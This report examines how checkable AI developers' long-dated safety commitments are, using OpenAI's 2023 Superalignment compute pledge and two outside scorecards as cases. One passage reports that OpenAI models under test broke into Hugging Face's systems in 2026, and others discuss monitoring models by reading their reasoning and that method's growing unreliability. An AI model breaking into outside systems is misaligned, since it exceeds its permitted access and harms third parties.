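# Holding AI developers to safety commitments that fall due years later

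## What a long-dated safety commitment is and what makes it checkable

A long-dated safety commitment is a public promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that outsiders can judge kept or broken only months or years later. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made many such promises since 2023. These include promises to provide money and computing power for safety research, to test models for dangerous abilities, and to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. The delay makes these promises hard to enforce. By the time one falls due, the people who made it may have left, competition may have made it harder to keep, and the company may have rewritten the page where it was published.

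Before most of these promises existed, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. It lists typical developer claims, including pledges not to build systems intended to cause harm and to act in line with society's interests, and observes that such claims are often too vague to assess with public information. The paper also says that this hurts developers, because a company that cannot verify its rivals' restraint has a reason to cut corners too.

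### Promises, safety cases and forecasts

A promise to act commits a developer to do something or to refrain from doing it. The developer largely controls whether it keeps the promise, so if it doesn't, it should explain why.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries relied on safety cases long before AI developers considered them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope determines how long the case applies. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The argument allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and better software around the model, and for a limited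 amount of further training. Once the system has improved beyond those allowances, the developer has to write a new case, because the old one can stop being true even if no one has broken a promise.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on safety cases for AI concentrates on release. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they take the system out of service. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that test aircraft not crashing is only part of the evidence for its safety.

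Claims about future capability are forecasts, such as that AI will do the work of a junior researcher by a certain year. A developer that gets one wrong has broken no promise. Forecasts still matter for safety, because developers use them to decide when safeguards have to be ready. They need resolution criteria, a test written in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, recommends a check that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is asking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively that the thing did or didn't happen. The question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" probably fails this check, since nobody has defined how to tell a goal that humans supplied from one they didn't.

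Even modest questions can turn out to be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet went to an arbiter.

### When a promise falls due

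The simplest promise is a dated milestone, which states a result and the calendar date when it is due. The date leaves no room to argue about when to check the promise, although people may still argue about the result.

A conditional commitment falls due when a stated event occurs. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. In the paper's worked example, the event is a model becoming able to coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and the model counts as capable if it gives that person a better than 10 percent chance of success. The developer may then release the model only where a determined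 user would reliably fail to get that help, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

It is hard to tell whether the event has occurred. The decisive experiment would be to have amateurs try to build a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can responsibly run it. Testers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. If the model scores poorly, they infer that it is still far from having the dangerous capability, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it has the capability. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the safeguards become due when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

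Most conditional commitments appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer will test its models for severe risks and act on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation nonprofit METR, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, and most of the others came after a pledge that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

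Standing promises have no due date. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for instance, were meant to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A company can break a standing promise at any time, and no set date requires anyone to check whether it has.

### Six parts of a checkable commitment

A promise is checkable if an outsider with only the published text could find out on the due date whether the developer kept it. The text must state whom the promise binds, what counts as done, when it falls due, what evidence the developer will publish, who judges the result, and what happens if the developer fails.

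Reporting rules for corporate climate targets already specify much of what makes a long-dated commitment checkable. The IFRS Foundation's *Climate-related targets* (2026), a staff paper on the international disclosure standard IFRS S2, lists what a company must disclose about each target, including the metric, the part of the company covered, the period, the base period from which the company measures progress, and any milestones. In the staff's view, it makes no difference whether the company calls its plan a target, a commitment or an objective. The same approach would suit AI developers, who have many softer words to choose from. However, the list does not include what happens if the company misses its target.

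Suppose that an imaginary developer, Larkmoor, announces in January 2027:

> We are committed to working with leading experts to keep our most powerful models secure.

Even Tetlock's clairvoyant, who can see the future, could not tell whether Larkmoor had kept this commitment. Larkmoor could arguably satisfy it with one paid consultation, and would not clearly have broken it even if someone stole all its models.

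The first problem is the word "we", because by the time anyone checks, Larkmoor may have merged, moved its models into a subsidiary or lost the executive who approved the text. The new version binds Larkmoor, its subsidiaries and any company that takes over its models, and it makes whoever is chief security officer at the time answerable. Real frameworks are often less specific about who is responsible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most appeared to spread responsibility over several roles.

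"Secure" has to be defined as an outcome that either happens or does not. Larkmoor could promise that an outside security firm will spend sixty working days trying to copy its models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) and will fail. The promise has to cover both the test and its result, because if Larkmoor promised only to hold the test, it would keep its word even if the testers copied everything. Metaculus advises question writers to think through edge cases, and an obvious one here is a firm that copies only part of a file. Larkmoor sets the limit at one percent of any model's weights.

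The test must end by 30 June 2028. Larkmoor must sign the contract with the firm by 31 December 2027, so outsiders can see whether the schedule is slipping six months before the deadline. The test covers every model in public service on 1 January 2028, so Larkmoor can't pass by withdrawing its weakest model that spring.

As evidence, Larkmoor will publish the firm's report by 31 July 2028, leaving out only what would help a thief. Metaculus also recommends a fallback in case the expected source never appears, and here a missing report counts as failure.

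Larkmoor should not judge its own compliance, so the firm gives the verdict and may publish it without Larkmoor's consent. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers, none had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. This arrangement still has a weakness, because Larkmoor chooses and pays the firm, and a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A stricter version would have a public body choose the firm.

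That leaves the consequence. If Larkmoor could miss the deadline, admit it candidly and carry on as before, the other five parts would produce a well-documented failure and nothing more. The finished pledge reads:

> Larkmoor, its subsidiaries and any company that takes over its models will have an outside security firm spend sixty working days trying to copy the weights of every model in public service on 1 January 2028. Larkmoor will sign the contract with the firm by 31 December 2027, and the test will end by 30 June 2028. Larkmoor keeps this promise if it meets both dates and the firm obtains no more than one percent of any model's weights. Larkmoor will publish the firm's report by 31 July 2028, without details that would help a thief. The firm alone decides whether Larkmoor has kept the promise, and it may publish its verdict without Larkmoor's consent. If the firm decides that Larkmoor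 has not kept the promise, or if no report has appeared by 31 July 2028, Larkmoor will not put any new model into public service until it passes a repeat test. Larkmoor's chief security officer is responsible for meeting these terms.

Few communications departments would choose this version over the original. Being checkable also doesn't make it a good promise. A hired team's failure over sixty days is weak evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do in a year, and Larkmoor might prepare for the test while neglecting duller and more useful defences. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

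Someone also has to check later whether the developer kept its commitment, and several tools help with this. A scorecard is a published grading of developers against stated criteria, usually by outsiders. A prior-commitment scorecard is a developer's own list of its earlier promises and their outcomes, published alongside its new ones. An escrowed prediction is a forecast that its author lodges with a third party or seals cryptographically, to be opened at a set time. The seal can be a hash, a short code computed from the text, which lets anyone check later that the text has not changed.

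### Why developers promise, and why they revise

Developers made many of these promises before any law required them to, partly because conditional commitments are easy to agree on. Karnofsky argues that someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon will also expect the safeguards soon, while a sceptic expects to do little beyond some testing. A promise also helps a company plan, because its teams know which safeguards they must have ready and by when, and the experience can later inform regulation. Karnofsky is an insider who helped to develop the idea and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president.

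AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, says that announcing a good action earns a company credit, makes it more likely to follow through and may prompt rivals to do the same. For measures that are costly and achieve little unless everyone adopts them, the site suggests that a company promise to act if it is assured that the other leading developers will join. Companies can also get credit for empty promises, and Brundage and colleagues reported accusations of "ethics washing" against companies whose conduct nobody could compare with their principles. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

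A developer may need to change even a commitment it made honestly, because keeping to a bad test makes nobody safer. Karnofsky describes the early commitments as experiments and warns that a year or two of learning could make today's tests and safeguards look ill-conceived. Buhl and colleagues go further, doubting that very specific commitments suit future systems that nobody yet understands well. They would let a developer commit to an outcome and use a safety case to argue that it has achieved it. This is more flexible, but checking the commitment then depends almost entirely on whoever reviews the safety case.

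Competition is another reason. Karnofsky suggests that early promises may contain an escape clause that releases a developer if a rival without similar commitments comes close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable, but as with "secure", someone has to define "close" and judge whether a rival meets the definition.

All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, so the practical problem is telling whether an update corrects a commitment or retreats from it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind's framework, which in version 2.0 described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company may have decided that the number was a poor measure, or it may have wanted more leeway. Outsiders couldn't tell which,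 because they had no log of changes with reasons. Under the climate standard, according to the consultancy RSM, a company may change its target if it is open about the change and explains why. For Larkmoor, that would mean posting the new pledge online beside the old one, with the date of the change and the reason for it, before the security firm starts work.

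## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power for alignment research

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged computing power for research on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by the researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced a new team that they would lead. OpenAI would dedicate to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, in practice mostly time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run their models. OpenAI also set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of the problem in four years, by July 2027.

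The goal depended on the compute because Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to help align more capable systems. First the team had to find ways to train models on tasks that people can't easily judge, search the resulting models for problematic behaviour, and check that its methods would catch models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

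The pledge had a number, a term and a resource that a company can count. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping it.

### What a fifth could mean

"Secured to date" limits the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later don't count. It is less clear whether "secured" covers only the chips already running or also those under contract for later years. The limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, and Leike's remark mentioned only "20% of compute".

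The schedule was just as unclear. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had 100,000 identical chips in the first year and doubled its fleet every year, to 200,000, 400,000 and then 800,000. If one chip running for a year provides one chip-year, the fleet would provide 1.5 million chip-years over the four years.

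| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years owed over four years | Share of all OpenAI's compute in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's output from the 2023 chips, spread over four years | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, in every one of the four years | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI runs, including later purchases | 300,000 | 20% |

The largest amount is fifteen times the smallest. The words "to date" rule out the last reading, though many newspaper readers probably understood the pledge that way. If "secured" also covered another 100,000 chips on order in July 2023, the first two amounts could double. A chip-year also provides much less computing power on an old chip model than on a new one.

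OpenAI also did not make clear who would receive the compute. It announced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, but then called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. On a fair reading, the compute was for superintelligence alignment in general, and the new team was where OpenAI would mainly use it. Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for measuring any of this, and the company did not promise to publish accounts of how it used the compute.

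### The team's ten months

The team lasted until May 2024. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but the sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

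The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One source said the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after this, and sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it compute. The remaining source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the pledge depended heavily on one executive's influence inside the company. The remaining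 source's account is worse for OpenAI, because it suggests the company never set the compute aside.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a ...". Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, elsewhere in the company.

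OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's questions about the missing compute. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. By Kahn's account, they favoured testing models already in development over theoretical work on making future ones safe.

OpenAI said it had moved the alignment researchers from a separate team into its wider research arm. They may well learn more by working beside the people who train the models. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. The change also made the pledge harder to check. Members of the separate team could compare the computing power it received with the promised fifth, but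 once the team was gone, OpenAI alone could decide which of its researchers' work counted as alignment.

### How OpenAI later described the pledge

In July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research, and what steps it was taking. If not, they asked what percentage it was dedicating. The senators, too, left out the words "to date" when they described the pledge.

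OpenAI replied that it had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the computing power it "had secured", spread over "a multi-year period". It added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping it. OpenAI did not say how much compute it had allocated so far. Altman made the same point on X, where, VentureBeat reported, he restated the commitment as at least 20 percent of OpenAI's compute for safety research.

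The reply matches the 2023 pledge in two ways. OpenAI did say then that it expected many teams to contribute, and "had secured" still limits the pledge to past compute, although few readers would notice. But the reply replaces "four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date, and "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", which is much broader. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was going to do anyway.

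OpenAI had a natural occasion to report its progress in February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers testing, security, research grants and much else, but not the compute pledge. The omission is consistent with the document's scope, which OpenAI had limited to commitments from two earlier summits.

A different 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026 and is easy to confuse with the pledge. After OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. This figure describes extra compute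 for particular projects in 2026, whereas the pledge was for a share of the compute secured by July 2023. Under the broad wording of 2024, however, OpenAI could arguably count the monitoring towards the pledge as well.

### What anonymous testimony can settle

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more precise figure for the team's share. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. The investigation drew on internal memos, notes and interviews with more than a hundred people, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a consumer-protection lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Tech Brew does not attribute the figure to a particular document or witness, or make clear whether it is a share of OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or of all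 the compute OpenAI had while the team existed.

Florida's complaint contains the same figure, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The complaint may have taken the number from the New Yorker article, which it relies on for its account of Altman's conduct, so it may not be a second confirmation. Some of the New Yorker's interviewees may also have spoken to Fortune two years earlier.

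Fortune's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI, or both. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork. People who take such a risk probably believe their information is worth reporting. But readers can't tell how senior the sources were, whether they had seen the budgets themselves, or how much they had relied on one another. People close to a disbanded team may also have a grievance.

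Even so, the Superalignment team very likely received far less than a fifth of the compute. People close to a team can know roughly how much compute it has and whether managers refuse its requests. All six sources agreed on the shortfall but disagreed about when it began, so they were not simply repeating an agreed story. Leike also complained of a shortage under his own name. OpenAI could have answered them all by publishing the team's share, and it had an obvious reason to do so if the share was close to 20 percent.

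Whether OpenAI has broken the pledge is a separate question, because the team's members had little reason to know what other teams were spending on alignment, and nobody could know in 2024 what OpenAI would spend by 2027. In the invented example, suppose that the team had 1.5 percent of the 100,000 original chips for ten months, or 1,250 chip-years. An even schedule would have provided about 4,200 chip-years under the narrowest reading and about 16,700 under the middle one. OpenAI could still satisfy the narrowest reading by giving alignment 2.3 percent of its 800,000 chips in the final year, even after depriving the team for which it announced the pledge of computing power.

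Published accounts of how OpenAI used its computing power could close this gap in a way that better testimony would not. OpenAI may not want rivals to know how many chips it has, but it could publish the percentage used for alignment without revealing the total. An outside auditor with access to the allocation records could certify each year what share of the July 2023 compute had gone to superintelligence alignment, using a definition that OpenAI had published in advance.

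### The goal for July 2027

The four-year goal has a clearer deadline than the compute pledge, but a vaguer test of whether it has been met. OpenAI explained in a footnote that a solution would need evidence good enough to persuade "the machine learning and safety community". That community has no membership list or way of voting, and its members disagree about how hard the problem is. The announcement also said that success was not guaranteed, so missing the deadline would not break a promise, whereas withholding the compute would.

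After OpenAI disbanded the team, neither of the two people it had publicly put in charge of the goal was still leading the work. The research plan partly survived. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist listed building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among the company's top priorities (Pachocki, 2026). The essay does not mention the 2023 pledge or the four-year goal.

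It does show how far away the goal was with ten months left. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But the company checked its models mainly by reading the reasoning they wrote out before answering, and this method was becoming less reliable. Researchers also lack a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to unfamiliar situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

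OpenAI had not met the footnote's standard for solving the problem by September 2026, since it had not convinced its own chief scientist. Automated research could speed up the work before July 2027. The 2023 announcement does not commit OpenAI to publishing an assessment when the four years end, so someone outside the company may have to ask for one, as the senators asked about the compute.

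## Outside scorecards: the White House commitments and the AI Safety Index

A scorecard covers many companies at once, whereas the senators who wrote to Sam Altman asked one company about one pledge. In 2025 a group of university researchers tested whether 16 companies could show that they had kept a set of promises to the White House. About twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers more broadly on their safety practices.

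### Eight promises and thirty tests

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text was three pages long, and the government created no mechanism for monitoring the companies. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

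*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept their commitments. The commitments did not include criteria for judging whether they had been kept, so the researchers split each one into narrower claims, staying close to the original wording, and wrote a test for each claim. This produced 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point.

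| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
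| Research the risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help to meet society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Because every indicator counts equally, a promise with more indicators has more influence on the total. Public reporting accounts for seven points and weight security for three. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which also helps to market the models. If the eight promises counted equally, the average company's score would drop from 53 to 49 percent and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

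Wang and colleagues used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, research papers and model documentation. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The whole team then settled their disagreements.

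A company scored zero if its documents fell short of the test or if the researchers found no relevant documents. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so on the other 23 indicators a company could have done exactly what it promised and still scored zero because it told nobody. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the rule on the grounds that the promises were public and high-profile, and that companies could control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

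### One promise, from wording to score

As part of the commitment on model weights, the companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", a way of noticing when someone inside the company may be about to steal or leak the weights. The programme had to be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues used a simpler test, which a company passes if it has such a programme for its models or AI services.

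Anthropic passed because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it scored zero because it had not clearly said that it used the service to protect its own AI systems. IBM and Nvidia failed for much the same reason. Google and Microsoft had not described a programme covering their models, and the researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI. The researchers gave Palantir all three points for weight security by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models.

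Neither result shows whether the company kept the promise. The test leaves out the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, so Anthropic earned its point for describing a programme, which might or might not work well. OpenAI's zero shows only that the researchers found no public description of one.

Palantir's default points also explain why the paper gives two averages for weight security. The abstract's 17 percent leaves out Palantir's three points, which gives a total of 8 out of a possible 48, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The results section's 22.9 percent includes them, which raises the total to 11 and leaves ten companies at zero. The lower figure is more informative because Palantir apparently had no frontier model to protect.

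The same practice inflated the score for marking AI-made sound and images. Half of the companies had no models that produced either but received full marks. In the full table of scores, seven of Palantir's 14 points came from promises that the researchers thought did not apply to it.

### What the companies scored

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3. In the final published paper by Wang and colleagues, the results section gives an average of 53.3 percent and the abstract gives 54. The conference's page for the paper gives 52.

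The evidence behind OpenAI's first place covers the year it disbanded its Superalignment team. The team's reported compute shortage could not affect the score, because the compute pledge was not one of the eight commitments and the reports came from the press. OpenAI earned its point for advancing safety research by developing its safety framework.

Some of the other points were also easy to earn. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI passed the test for outside red-teaming by taking part in one joint exercise, although the promise applied to every major release of a new model covered by the commitments. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Meta earned a child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

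Other tests were strict. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two points for information sharing, which accounts for about 7 percentage points of the gap. The members also include the largest developers, which may publish more about their models.

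Several companies had published their own accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta, for instance, counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers counted only information that was not already public. They preferred a page where Anthropic listed each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken. They recommended that future commitments require something similar, such as a report from each company after six months on what it had done.

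### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. It published the third edition of its index in December 2025 and the fourth in July 2026. For each edition, its staff gather evidence from company documents, tests of the models, press reports and a survey of the companies. They sort the evidence into six domains:

- risk assessment
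- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded eight companies on 35 indicators in December 2025 and nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026. An outside panel assigned the grades, with eight members in 2025 and seven in 2026. Most members were academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each member graded the domains closest to their own expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

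The grades follow the American university scale, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). The institute averages the panel's grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. It publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential.

The survey has about 35 questions on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, including whistleblower protection, outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. Five companies answered each time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered in 2025 but not in 2026, while Meta did the reverse. Answering is voluntary, but one of the indicators records whether a company answered.

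### From December 2025 to July 2026

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

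OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the July table, although its grade is still C+ in the text of the same edition. A change that small means very little, especially since two panel members had left and one had joined. The declines of xAI and DeepSeek are much larger and harder to dismiss.

In the text of the July edition, the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. This is the edition's most important finding about long-dated commitments. Reviewers said that Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in 2026, had replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. They said OpenAI's updated framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google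 DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had backslid too. These are the reviewers' interpretations, and the companies might describe the changes differently.

Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause for early promises. The reviewers object that if every developer may relax its safeguards when its rivals do, each has less reason to keep them. The July edition also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for one. But no company had committed to moving first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

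Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies had also reversed their bans on military uses of their models. The July edition added an indicator for military use.

Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind received a lower grade for safety frameworks, dropping from C+ to C. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B-, Meta's rose from D+ to C-, and OpenAI's stayed at C+. Anthropic's B- was the highest framework grade in either edition, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

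There are reasonable explanations for this. The grade covers how a company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks, and a new framework can be more detailed on all of these while promising less. Some of the revisions may also have come before the December edition, so the panel could already have taken them into account. Still, someone who read only the grades, or only the summary of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), would not learn that a company had withdrawn a promise. The summary mentions Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to combat "existential" threats.

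Readers can also track smaller promises by comparing the text of the two editions. The Future of Life Institute reported in December that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy soon, and by July Anthropic was one of two companies that had published one. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, indicated in 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk. In July the reviewers still gave it an F for existential safety and described its approach of deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity".

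### Testing promises and grading practice

The study of the White House commitments addresses a narrow question, and a company can easily challenge a score of zero by pointing to a document the researchers missed. However, the study describes only the end of 2024. A company that passed every test that December could have stopped complying a month later without affecting its score.

The AI Safety Index can show such changes because the institute repeats it. But it measures general practice, so a company can make up for a withdrawn promise by improving something else. The criteria also change between editions. In December the institute dropped two indicators and added others, and in July it added one for serious safety incidents as well as the one for military use.

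For promises that last for years, it would be better to repeat the narrow tests every year and record any change in the promises' wording. Much of the preparation is already done, because Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and sources for reuse. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website, similarly focuses on a single set of promises.

### Disclosure and conduct

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a careful company that says little may score worse than a careless one with thorough documentation. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also uses investigative journalism, which can reveal things that companies would rather not publish, but only those that journalists happen to find.

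The two projects treat missing evidence differently. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so the institute decided that it could not assess this and looked instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models. Wang and colleagues did score weight protection, and most companies got zero. The institute's reviewers were also less consistent in how they treated missing information. On whistleblowing at companies that had published very little, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation.

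Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators for weight security using public documents, so others could probably disclose as much. This is persuasive for simple facts, such as whether a company has an insider threat programme, but less so for how well the programme works, which an outside auditor could check in confidence.

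A low score therefore means that a company has not shown that it kept its promise, which is a weaker claim than saying it broke the promise. This is still a fair criticism of a company that took public credit for the promise and has the evidence of whether it was kept.

### Judgment and independence

Critics can also object that the index reflects the opinions of a small panel, whose members choose their own weights, and that outsiders cannot see who gave which grade. The institute replies that it chose experts without conflicts of interest, gave them a scale based on absolute standards and published the evidence they used. It concedes that the panellists' backgrounds inevitably influence their judgments.

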